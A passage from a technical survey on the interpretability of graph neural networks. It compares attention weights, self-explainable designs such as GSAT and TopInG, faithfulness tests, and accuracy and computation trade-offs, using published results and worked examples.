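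The artificial tasks may have put attention at a disadvantage in another way. Ying and colleagues describe BA-Shapes as having no node features. If all nodes start with the same vector, a standard GAT can't tell them apart, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Its weights would then depend only on how many neighbours each node has. An attention network needs extra information or a different formula for its weights on such a graph to be meaningful.

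### When weights and measured importance agreed

Attention weights agreed best with measured importance in single-layer networks that concentrated the weights on a few neighbours, as in the robot teams. In the traffic graphs, attention also identified the relevant neighbour when the same ranking of neighbours suited every node, or when a better scoring function let the network learn a more complicated rule. For lidar, the evidence that attention reflects importance is stronger for groups of classes than for the order of individual classes.

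None of these studies shows how the agreement changes as layers are added. The traffic and robot networks each had one attention layer, and Panagiotaki and colleagues tested only the last layer of a fixed network. Hu and colleagues used three layers on one large citation graph, but reported their removal test only for datasets on which they used a single layer.

Bissessur and colleagues varied the number of message-passing layers before attention in their robot-localisation model, but only to compare performance. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.34 with one layer, 0.72 with two and 0.54 with three. They tested the explanations only for the two-layer version. Attention came second to Integrated Gradients with a small share of the nodes selected, and did worse with more selected.

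Shin and colleagues' comparison of two and three layers is therefore the most direct evidence on depth, but it concerns how to combine edge weights more than what a single weight in a deep layer means. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the number of layers fixed, move one attention layer from the input towards the output, and at each position compare that layer's weights with the effects of removing nodes.

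## Attention attached to the input graph by design

A designer can avoid the question of what a deep weight refers to by attaching the weights to the original graph. Self-explainable GNNs do this with two parts, an extractor $e$ and a classifier $g$:

$$\hat{y} = g(e(G)).$$

In these designs, a GNN called the extractor scores the edges or nodes of the input graph $G$, and the classifier predicts from the graph weighted by those scores. The extractor computes the scores from deep features, but they multiply parts of the input, and each edge has one score instead of one per layer and head. The best-known design is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). Miao, Liu and Li (2022) proposed it in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, partly because they considered ordinary graph attention unreliable as an explanation.

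### How GSAT works

For each training graph, GSAT goes through four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and outputs a probability $p_{uv}$.
3. The model keeps each edge with probability $p_{uv}$ and drops it otherwise, independently of the other edges.
4. The same GNN, with a different last layer, runs on the remaining graph and predicts the label.

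A yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of step 3. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta \sum_{(u,v) \in E} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

The second term penalises each probability for departing from a preset rate $r$, which is 0.7 by default. This limits how much information about the input graph reaches the classifier. With $r$ at 0.7, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 0.7, 0.36 for a probability of 1, and 1.20 for a probability of 0. If an edge doesn't help the prediction, its probability moves towards 0.7, so the classifier loses the edge in 30% of training passes and can't depend on it. If the classifier needs an edge, the benefit of keeping it in every pass outweighs the 0.36 penalty, and its probability moves towards 1. The explanation consists of the edges with probabilities close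 to 1.

An irrelevant edge in GSAT has a weight of about 0.7, so a heatmap with a scale from 0 to 1 would colour it quite strongly. Miao and colleagues rank the edges instead. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so they don't shrink in larger graphs, and an explanation can be any size and have several separate pieces.

GSAT was tested on data with known relevant edges. In BA-2Motifs, each random graph contains one of two motifs, a house or a ring of five nodes, which determines its class. In Mutag, the relevant parts are the NO2 and NH2 groups of molecules that cause mutations. Spurious-Motif has three classes, each with its own motif. In its training set, the rest of the graph also matches the class with probability $b$, but in the test set the rest of the graph is unrelated to the class. The table gives the AUC for finding the relevant edges.

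| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | Digits (MNIST-75SP) | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| PGExplainer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GraphMask | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GSAT | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GNN | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

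GSAT clearly finds the planted parts better on most of these datasets. But the three post-hoc explainers were explaining ordinary GNNs, and some of their errors may correctly show that those networks relied on something other than the planted parts.

Random sampling contributes considerably to the AUC. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.7$, using the probabilities directly as weights lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.56, and removing only the penalty lowered it to 0.66. With PNA, a stronger underlying network, the AUC was 0.87 for the full method, 0.76 with the probabilities as weights, and 0.79 without the penalty.

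A model can rank the right edges highly and still fail to use them well. The version that started from a trained GNN had the better AUC, 0.84 against 0.72, but it classified only 40% of the test graphs correctly, against 44% for the version trained from scratch (last column of the table). With three classes, 40% is not much better than guessing.

Miao and colleagues also prove that if an invertible function maps a certain subgraph to the label, apart from independent noise, then that subgraph is an optimal solution of the information objective behind GSAT. Invertibility is a strong condition because the label must also determine the subgraph, which allows only one pattern per class. The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal solutions.

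### Averaging over subgraphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object to what such models do with their weights. If $p_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$, the prediction should be an average over all the subgraphs $S$ that could result:

$$F(p; G) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} f(S) \prod_{e \in S} p_e \prod_{e \notin S} (1 - p_e).$$

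*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* argues that GSAT and similar models run the classifier $f$ on one graph in which each edge $e$ has strength $p_e$, rather than averaging $f$'s predictions over random subgraphs that keep each edge with probability $p_e$. The two results generally differ once the classifier has more than one layer, even if all its layers are linear.

A message can cross an edge in one layer and return along it in the next. If a sampled subgraph includes the edge with probability $p$, the edge is either present for both crossings or missing for both, so a share $p$ of the message survives on average. In the weighted graph, each crossing multiplies the message by $p$, so a share $p^2$ survives. When $p$ is 0.5, that is a quarter of the message instead of half.

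As explanations, the scores may then misstate how the prediction depends on the edges. Chen and colleagues measured how sensitive predictions were to small changes in the highlighted subgraph, which they call counterfactual fidelity. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was low compared with that of a simulation of the proper average.

Computing the exact average over all subgraphs would take $2^m$ runs for a graph with $m$ edges, or about 33 million for a molecule with 25 bonds. The Graph Multilinear Net (GMT) instead approximates the average with randomly sampled subgraphs during training. It then fits a new classifier to the trained extractor without sampling. The reported improvements are up to 10% in both explanation and prediction across 12 datasets.

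### Several possible reasons for one label

In *TopInG*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025) address the assumption that each class has one pattern. Molecules can have the same biological activity because of different functional groups. The researchers found that GSAT and GMT became much worse at finding the relevant parts of the graphs as those parts became more varied.

TopInG scores every edge, then builds up the graph by adding edges from the highest score to the lowest, recording when connected pieces and cycles appear and how long they last. This technique is called persistent homology. Training rewards a large difference between the records for the highlighted part of the graph and the records for the rest. Another training term sorts the scores into two groups, centred on 0.25 and 0.75, to keep them from all settling at one value, which can happen in GSAT.

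The table again gives the AUC for finding the relevant edges. GMT-lin is a simpler variant of GMT. According to Azzolin and colleagues, it differs from GSAT only in its number of weighted message-passing layers, so its results don't test the sampling remedy. CINPP is a network for structures richer than ordinary graphs.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | House or grid | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | Mutag | Benzene |
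|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GMT-lin | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| TopInG | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GSAT with CINPP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| TopInG with CINPP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TopInG does best where the relevant parts of the graph vary or contain cycles, but it does worse than GSAT on Mutag. The NO2 and NH2 groups in Mutag contain no cycles, so there may be little for the topological term to detect.

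Xin and colleagues prove that the true subgraph is the only optimum of their loss if it has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and no smaller part of it carries the full label information. But a model can find the right edges and still predict poorly. In an ablation without the term that sorts the scores, the AUC for identifying edges on a dataset of houses and grids was still 0.99, but prediction accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. TopInG also passes the topological records of both parts of the graph to its final classifier, so the part it marks as irrelevant can influence the prediction directly.

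### How information gets around the highlighted part

TopInG is not unusual in this. In their work on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues compared popular modular GNNs on four design choices and found that they fail to implement all of them fully:

- **Hard scores.** With graded scores, an edge outside the explanation still carries part of its message. In GSAT, an edge at the default rate carries 70% of it.
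- **Readout from the explanation only.** If the readout covers all nodes, nodes outside the explanation still contribute to the final vector.
- **Raw features.** If the classifier receives node vectors from the extractor, each highlighted node already contains information about its neighbours, so the blending problem returns.
- **Local aggregation.** Some networks add a virtual node connected to every other node, which can carry information from anywhere in the graph.

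GSAT uses raw features, but its scores are soft and its readout covers the whole graph, so edge weights can miss much of what the model uses. Suppose the task is to tell whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. A GIN adds each node's own features to the sum from its neighbours, so it could count the colours even if every edge had a weight of zero, and an edge heatmap would not show which features it relied on.

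These gaps also affect generalisation. Azzolin and colleagues point out that a model can correctly extract the part of the graph that determines the label in every setting, yet fail in a new setting because the rest of the graph still influences its prediction.

### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Whether a faithfulness test can detect such leaks depends on the test. Azzolin and colleagues proved that an explanation that is highly faithful by one measure can be arbitrarily unfaithful by another, depending on the model and the graph. The measures differ in which changes to the graph they allow. On an artificial motif dataset, the researchers compared two tests. The first replaced the unhighlighted part of the graph with that of another graph and also removed random edges, while the second only removed random edges. On the first test, GSAT had a sufficiency score of 78 and a rival model,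 LECI, scored 81. On the second, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82, so the ranking reversed. The gaps are small, but if a paper reports only one of the tests, its choice of test determines which model ranks higher.

Common tests of necessity can fail to penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. In a row of nodes where each node sends messages to the one before it, only the edge from the second node affects how a one-layer GNN labels the first. Suppose one explanation highlights just this edge, and another highlights the whole row. Deleting either explanation cuts off the first node in the same way, so a test that deletes the entire explanation gives both the same score. Deleting a random share of the highlighted edges doesn't distinguish them either, because the important edge is equally likely to be deleted in both cases.

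The usual test deletes a random share of the highlighted edges. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number, based on the average graph size in the dataset. The more irrelevant edges an explanation contains, the less likely this is to remove an important one. When the explanation for GSAT grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their score fell from 54 to 34, while the usual test's score rose slightly from 18 to 21.

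### The smallest sufficient subgraph

Even a model without leaks may give explanations of limited use, because its loss rewards small ones. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, define a trivial explanation as a smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction as the full graph when it is the classifier's only input. They prove that GSAT, GMT and related models reach their minimum loss exactly when all their explanations are trivial. The proof assumes that the extractor assigns only extreme scores, that the model is always right, and that its classifier would label any graph correctly, including fragments.

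Trivial explanations can fail to distinguish very different rules. Consider two classifiers:

- Rule A accepts a graph if it has at least one edge.
- Rule B accepts a graph if no node is isolated.

When both rules accept a graph, a single edge from it is enough for either rule to accept, so their trivial explanations are identical. Trivial explanations of rejections under rule B are just as unhelpful. If a graph has three nodes and only the first two are joined, a user would expect the third to be highlighted. But rule B rejects any of the three nodes taken alone, because a single node is isolated, so each one is a trivial explanation.

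Highlighted edges can also be unnecessary for the prediction. If rule A accepts a triangle and the model highlights one of its edges, deleting that edge leaves the other two, and the prediction stays the same.

The same analysis defends self-explainable GNNs for an important family of tasks, in which the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain motif. For these tasks, a trivial explanation for a positive graph is also a *prime implicant*. The prediction stays the same however much of the rest of the graph one adds back, and no smaller part of the explanation has this property. A house in BA-2Motifs is an example, and many chemistry tasks have this form. For rule B, a single edge is not a prime implicant, because adding back an unconnected node changes the answer.

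For tasks that don't fit, Azzolin and colleagues propose a Dual-Channel GNN, which combines a self-explainable GNN for motifs with a simple, readable rule for properties that don't depend on the connections. The model learns whether to use one or both. On three artificial and five real datasets, it performed as well as or better than common self-explainable GNNs.

### Explanations unrelated to the decision

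The result on trivial explanations assumes that the classifier labels fragments correctly. Training doesn't enforce this, because the classifier only receives fragments produced by its own extractor. The two can learn an arbitrary code in which the choice of fragment signals the label. The models with green and violet nodes, described earlier, can be perfectly accurate in this way.

A graph with five blue nodes, three red, one green and one violet has the label "more blue". The extractor runs on the whole graph, so it can compare the numbers of blue and red nodes. It gives the violet node a score of 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and otherwise gives that score to the green node. The classifier only has to map violet to "more blue" and green to the other class. Every graph contains both a green and a violet node, so these nodes reveal the label only through the extractor's choice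 between them.

The proof by Azzolin and colleagues shows that nothing in the loss counts against this. With GSAT's loss applied to nodes and $r = 0.7$:

| Explanation | Task error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The violet node | 0 | 0.36 |
| One blue node | 0 | 0.36 |
| All eight red and blue nodes | 0 | 2.85 |

All other nodes stay at 0.7 and add no penalty. If an explanation must contain at least one node and scores must be either 0.7 or 1, the minimum penalty is 0.36, so highlighting only the violet node is optimal. Highlighting the nodes that the extractor counted gives a penalty eight times as large. The theorem covers GSAT, GMT-lin and three other designs. It requires noise-free labels and, for each class, a node that appears in every graph, though an extension covers recurring subgraphs.

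GSAT's guarantee also allows an explanation that encodes the label without including the motif that determines it. Suppose two equally common classes each have one fixed motif, and every graph also contains a green node and a violet node. Selecting the motif gives the classifier one bit of information about the label and carries one bit about the graph. Selecting the green node for one class and the violet node for the other does the same, so the two explanations score equally under the information objective.

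Azzolin and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that such solutions exist. To see whether training finds them, they trained several models using each model's ordinary loss and settings that favour small explanations. SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation directly, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The rejection rates come from a test explained below.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | Typical highlights |
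|---|---|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| More red or more blue | DIR, 1% of nodes | 98.0% | 70.2% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Molecules that cause mutations | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms |
| Film review sentences | DIR, 10% of words | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
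| Film review sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Film review sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

None of these models was trained to hide the features it uses. The 1% and 10% limits are severe, since DIR's original versions kept 50% or 60% of the graph on the first and last tasks. The digit results are also ambiguous, because the background can itself reveal the digit. The red and blue task avoids this ambiguity because its green and violet nodes are irrelevant by construction. The same designs can also give sensible explanations, as GSAT did on the digits and SMGNN did on the sentences, but a user cannot control which kind training will produce.

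### A stricter test

The rejection rates come from the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues designed for this failure. It keeps the explanation $R$, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph, and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between predictions. It is in effect a test of whether $R$ has the first property of a prime implicant. Trying every $G'$ would take too long, so they test 50 per graph and reject the explanation if any of them changes the predicted class.

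In the example, one $G'$ contains the violet node, the three red nodes and only two of the blue ones. The extractor switches to green and the prediction changes, which reveals the flaw in the explanation. Older tests can miss this flaw. Removing edges changes nothing, because the label depends only on colours. Keeping only the explanation also fails to reveal the flaw when the explanation is a green node, because a graph with no red or blue nodes counts as a tie, for which the extractor chooses green again.

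Explanations of this kind can also be planted on purpose, usually with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues compared the tests on models with planted explanations. On the red and blue task, EST rejected 48–49% of the explanations, the test that removes everything outside the explanation rejected 12–32%, and the test that removes random edges rejected 0–11%. On the digits, EST rejected all of the explanations.

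EST still misses about half the bad explanations on the red and blue task, although it catches more when it tests more subgraphs. It may also reject a good explanation because an altered graph is unlike the training data. EST's developers accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a misleading explanation that passes. EST also can't detect when an explanation is too large. GSAT's explanations of film reviews all passed because they contained the whole sentence, which left nothing to add back.

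### Explaining the explanation

A less demanding check is to run the model again on its own explanation. If the highlighted edges are the ones that matter, their scores should stay about the same. Tai and colleagues found that some scores change, mostly those of irrelevant edges.

They hypothesise that the model gives some edges a stable high or low score based on the features of their end nodes, while other edges' scores depend mainly on the surrounding messages and so change on the second run. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, changes in an edge's score were only moderately correlated with changes around it if the edge was irrelevant, and less correlated if it was important. Stronger pressure towards small explanations raised the correlation for important edges. At the strongest setting, this correlation could exceed the one for irrelevant edges, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

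The strength of this pressure is hard to choose. Weak pressure lets redundant edges into the explanation, as Tai and colleagues found in their earlier work, but strong pressure can remove the evidence or encourage a private code.

Their fix, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's scores in the first and second run, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 and then 0.4, while an important one scores 0.7 and then 0.68. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.48 and 0.69, which puts them in the right order.

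The correction improved the AUC for finding the relevant edges in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. For GSAT on Benzene, the AUC rose from 0.907 to 0.922. The correction adds 4–6% to the computation, while combining the explanations of five separately trained models adds about 400%. Using both worked better than the ensemble alone.

However, the model made its prediction using the original scores, so the corrected scores describe something slightly different from what it did. The correction had a mixed effect on a common faithfulness measure. Tai and colleagues partly address the mismatch by briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected explanations, which raised accuracy in all 16 cases, by up to 8 points.

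A model can also pass the stability check while using a private code. The model for the red and blue task highlights green again when it receives only its green node, but switches to green when it receives only the violet node. The check therefore exposes one class of bad explanations and misses the other.

### Which premises hold

Attaching attention to the input graph satisfies premise 2, that each weight applies to an identifiable part of the input. The classifier uses an edge's weight in every layer, so a weight of zero removes all of that edge's messages, and the weight applies to the edge itself rather than to information mixed from the surrounding neighbourhood. This holds only if the classifier takes raw features as input.

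Attaching attention to the input graph by design helps with premise 1, because each weight controls the messages along its edge. But in GSAT, a weight of 0.7 marks an edge as irrelevant while letting most of its message through. The example of a returning message also shows that a weight's effect may not be proportional to its size.

Premise 3, that the signal has no other route, depends on the rest of the design. Hard scores and a readout restricted to the highlighted part block the obvious routes, but the extractor's choice of what to highlight remains. Premise 4 fails here because the classifier can infer the answer from that choice itself. Moving the weights closer to the input can't prevent this as long as the extractor computes them from the whole graph. Scoring each node from its own features alone would stop the extractor from counting red and blue nodes, but it would also stop it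 from recognising a house.

Premise 5, that equally good models give similar weights, is no safer to assume here than with ordinary attention. The green and violet nodes show that it can fail completely. Even on motif tasks, a graph with two house motifs has two equally good explanations.

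## Accuracy, computation and interpretability compared

Attention weights on the input graph are easier to interpret than weights on deep features. According to Knyazev and colleagues, attention on the input graph also requires less computation, but attention on deeper features performs better. If so, anyone who wants interpretable weights may have to accept a less accurate network. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the difference in computation, but there is little evidence on accuracy.

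### What deeper features add

Knyazev and colleagues placed attention differently in different tasks:

| Task | Layers | Attention multiplies | Scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLORS | 2 | Raw colours | A single learned vector |
| TRIANGLES | 3 | Hidden features, in two places | A separate GNN |
| MNIST-75SP | 3 | Hidden features | A single learned vector |
| PROTEINS | 3 | Hidden features | A single learned vector |
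| COLLAB and D&D | 3 | Hidden features | A small two-layer network |

They published no comparison of attention at different layers of the same network, so their claim about accuracy rests on their own report of what worked. Bissessur and colleagues came closer with their robot-localisation model, but each layer they added before attention also made the whole network deeper.

The claim is still plausible, for different reasons on different tasks. In TRIANGLES, attention needs deeper features because the raw ones don't show which nodes belong to triangles. In MNIST-75SP, the raw features include brightness, which is enough to separate the digit from the background in a clean image. Deeper features could help there only by reducing noise or making training easier.

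Averaging can reduce noise. Suppose bright patches have a brightness of 1 and dark ones 0, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Ranking single patches by brightness gives an AUC of 0.96. Averaging each patch with three neighbours of the same kind halves the noise and raises the AUC above 0.999. But at the edge of the digit, averaging can put patches in the wrong order. A bright patch with three dark neighbours ends up at 0.25, and a dark patch with three bright neighbours at 0.75. Deeper features may help attention find the right region but make it worse at finding the region's outline.

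The number of layers can also understate how much a network mixes node features. One layer of the ChebyGIN for TRIANGLES combines features from up to six hops away, and one layer of the ChebyNet for the digits does so from up to three. These layers have separate parameters for each distance, so a node's own features are not necessarily lost. But even an attention weight on the first hidden layer may reflect features from most of a 25-node graph.

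Accuracy may depend on computing scores from deep features, but interpretability and the amount of computation saved depend on what the scores multiply. A network can apply these scores to the input, as GSAT does, but producing them requires additional computation.

### What early attention saves

Take a graph with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 directed messages, and a network with three layers of 64 channels (numbers per node). In each layer, passing the messages takes 64 operations per message, and multiplying each node's vector by a matrix takes 64² operations per node. One layer costs

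$$10{,}000 \times 64 + 1{,}000 \times 64^2 = 4{,}736{,}000$$

operations, and three layers cost about 14.2 million. Suppose attention keeps 30% of the nodes. If these are scattered at random, about 9% of the messages remain, because a message survives only if both its end nodes do.

| Where the network drops nodes | Operations (millions) | Share of the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.2 | 100% |
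| Before the first layer | 3.9 | 27% |
| After the first layer | 7.3 | 51% |
| After the second layer | 10.8 | 76% |
| Before the first layer, with scores from a three-layer GNN of 32 channels | 7.9 | 56% |
| Before the first layer, with scores from a three-layer GNN of 64 channels | 18.1 | 127% |

If the remaining nodes lie close together, the network keeps more messages, but these add little computation because the matrix multiplications account for 86% of the total. Even if the network kept 30% of the messages, dropping nodes before the first layer would leave 30% of the full network's computation instead of 27%.

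The first four rows exclude the computation needed to score the nodes. Scoring each node with a single vector adds less than half a percentage point. A GNN that computes the scores has to run on the whole graph before the network can drop any nodes. With 32 channels, the width Knyazev and colleagues give for their scoring networks on TRIANGLES, this GNN doubles the computation for early attention. With 64 channels, it makes the total higher than without attention. GSAT's soft weights drop no edges, and it runs the same GNN twice on the full graph, so it takes about twice the computation.

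In practice, attention may not drop many nodes. When Knyazev and colleagues tuned top-k pooling, keeping nearly all the nodes usually worked best. On TRIANGLES, for example, they kept 100% with unsupervised attention and 97% with supervised attention, though they kept only 30% on the digits.

Late attention can also require little computation if the early layers are narrow. The digit network's layers have 4, 64 and 512 channels, so about 99% of the matrix multiplication happens in the last one. Dropping nodes after the first layer would save almost as much computation as dropping them at the input.

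Removing each node in turn takes far more computation. In the example, explaining one prediction takes 1,000 extra passes, or about 14 billion operations. Weak supervision needs these extra passes only once, on the training graphs. For 60,000 digits with up to 75 nodes each, it could still take 4.5 million extra passes, or up to 75 per digit, while training went through each digit 30 times. Afterwards, the attention layer scores every node with almost no extra computation.

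GATT takes much less computation than node removal, since it needs only a few matrix products after an ordinary forward pass. But it doesn't reduce the computation the network needs, because every layer still runs on the whole graph.

### A deep scoring network and one simple layer

Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, accept the cost of a deep scoring network in return for a simple final computation. Their model has a single propagation layer, which multiplies the features by

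$$R = (p(L) + Q)^{-1} Q.$$

Here $L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are connected, $p$ is a learned polynomial, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scores $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, one per node. A separate GNN of any depth, the Q-network, computes these scores. For one feature $x$, the output $z = Rx$ is the exact minimum of

$$\sum_i q_i (x_i - z_i)^2 + z^\top p(L)\, z.$$

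If $q_i$ is large, the first term keeps the output at node $i$ close to the node's own feature. The second term pulls the output towards a pattern that depends on the graph, such as similar values at neighbouring nodes.

For example, take two connected nodes with features 1 and 0, and let $p(\lambda)$ be almost exactly $\lambda/2$, which favours similar neighbours. If both scores are 10, the outputs are 0.95 and 0.05. If the second node's score drops to 0.1, the outputs are 0.99 and 0.83, so the second node takes on most of its neighbour's value.

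A node can have a low score and still be important. In one task, a path joins two cliques (groups of nodes all connected to each other), and the model has to tell whether the cliques are fewer than four steps apart. The model was 99.9% accurate on average, yet the nodes on the path had very low scores, even though the path determines the answer. Someone who treated these scores as ordinary attention weights would conclude that the path didn't matter.

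On COLORS, all five training runs reached 100% accuracy, but only on graphs of the original size, not the larger ones where ordinary attention had failed. In the best run, green nodes almost always had higher scores than the others. But the heatmap's colour scale runs from 10 to a million, and in the two-node example a score of 10 already preserves about 95% of a node's own feature, so a large difference on the heatmap may have little effect on the layer's output. Other solutions had high scores everywhere, with no necessary link to green. Tremblay and colleagues point out that the network doesn't need to single out green nodes, because it can solve the task by ignoring the graph's edges.

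In the Triangles task of Tremblay and colleagues, a model must decide whether a graph contains one triangle or none, unlike in the counting task of Knyazev and colleagues. Accuracy averaged 95% and reached 99.4% in the best run, where the triangle's corners had higher scores than other nodes. With different settings, including a fixed polynomial, accuracy again averaged 95%, but the corners had low scores and the other nodes had high ones. Tremblay and colleagues consider both explanations equally valid. Premise 5, that equally good models give similar weights, therefore fails here too.

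Tremblay and colleagues prove that, for a given polynomial, different scores always produce a different matrix $R$. The scores therefore affect the computation, but another training run might not arrive at the same ones. The scores also don't show how the model found the triangle. All nodes start with the same feature in this task, and the Q-network has 20 layers, so much of the detection probably happens in the Q-network. They acknowledge that the Q-network may still learn shortcuts or encode the label in its scores.

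The scores are more convincing as a summary of a whole dataset. In another experiment, Tremblay and colleagues varied how much information artificial graphs carried in their features and in their connections. The median score fell smoothly as the useful information moved from the features to the connections.

One of their tasks, predicting a graph's diameter, also shows a small trade-off between accuracy and readability. The version of the model with the clearer explanation had an average error of 1.20. A version with other settings reduced the error to 1.12, but its polynomial was harder to understand.

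The layer requires a lot of computation because it solves a system of equations for every feature. With an iterative solver, the number of operations grows as $dTKm$ for $d$ features, $T$ iterations, a polynomial of degree $K$ and $m$ edges, compared with $dm$ for an ordinary layer such as GIN. Tremblay and colleagues mostly use $K = 5$ and at most 30 iterations, so mixing takes up to 150 times as many operations as in an ordinary layer. In the 1,000-node example, this comes to 96 million operations, nearly seven times as many as the full three-layer network uses, and the Q-network adds more. Training also requires solving a second system for the gradients.

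### Making hidden features readable

Magister and Liò leave attention in the hidden layers and try to make the features there readable. Each layer of their Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) mixes a node's ordinary features with its concept vector, passes messages, and uses a softmax to turn the result into a new concept vector. A "pure" version passes on only concept vectors. The table compares accuracies, in per cent, with those of a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a GAT on seven of the paper's 11 datasets.

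| Dataset | CGC | Pure CGC | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 47.1 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| Tree-Cycle | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 50.6 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| House-Colour | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 48.1 |

Most of GAT's very low scores are weak evidence about attention, because all nodes start with the same features in most of the artificial datasets, as in BA-Shapes. Magister and Liò also added a softmax to both baselines to extract concepts from them, so neither is exactly the standard network. All four networks score within about two percentage points of one another on House-Colour and Mutagenicity, which have informative node features. Readable features don't seem to reduce accuracy on these two datasets. In Magister and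 Liò's table, GCN scores higher than CGC on Grid-House and slightly higher on BA-Community and House-Colour, although they write that CGC beats both baselines on every artificial dataset.

It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from attention. Attention's share of the edge weights, $\gamma$, stayed below 0.4 in most CGC layers on four of the five node-labelling datasets. In one example from a pure CGC layer, a node at the bottom of a house has attention weights of 0.48 and 0.34 for its neighbours in the house, and 0.18 for a node outside it. These weights look sensible, but $\gamma$ is only 0.10 in that layer, so nine tenths of the edge weights come from fixed weights based on the graph's connections.

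The concepts also leave out some of the information the network uses. On Mutagenicity, a simple classifier given only the concepts from CGC's last layer was 71.7% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the network. The classifier reached 72.5% with the GCN's concepts. The advantage of CGC is that a user can follow the concepts from layer to layer.

The extra computation should be small. Ordinary features and concept vectors go through the same matrix, so a network can mix them first and multiply once.

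### Exact sums instead of attention

Other designs give up attention weights and make the prediction an exact sum of contributions. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace a network's usual matrix multiplications and ReLUs with B-cos transforms, which respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the learned weights. The prediction is then exactly

$$\hat{y} = W(X, A)\, x,$$

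where $x$ contains the raw features of all nodes and the matrix $W$ depends on the features $X$ and the connections $A$. One forward and one backward pass are enough to calculate each node's contribution.

The contributions add up to the prediction, but they don't show what would happen without a node, because removing it would also change $W$. The method also requires messages to be summed, so it doesn't yet work with attention. The F1 scores show what it costs in accuracy:

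| Dataset | GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (activity against lung cancer) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (activity against HIV) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| PATTERN (labelling nodes) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Digits (MNIST-75SP) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Groß and colleagues could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on all datasets, so its results here may be too low. On the digits, the AUC for finding the right nodes was 0.99 for B-cos, 0.86 for GSAT and 0.64 for GNNExplainer. An explanation took 0.9 milliseconds with B-cos, 0.7 with GSAT and 327 with GNNExplainer.

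The setting $B$ controls how closely inputs must match the weights, so researchers can vary the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without changing the design. Raising $B$ from 1 to 2 improved both the predictions on real molecules and the explanations on artificial tasks. Raising it above 2 improved the explanations further but made the predictions slightly worse.

Additive GNNs restrict the model further. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) introduced GNAN, which learns one function for each feature and one for the distance between nodes. It multiplies their values for every pair of nodes and adds up the results. A user can plot these functions and see the whole model. GNAN requires more computation, however, because 1,000 nodes form a million pairs, compared with 10,000 messages in the earlier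 example.

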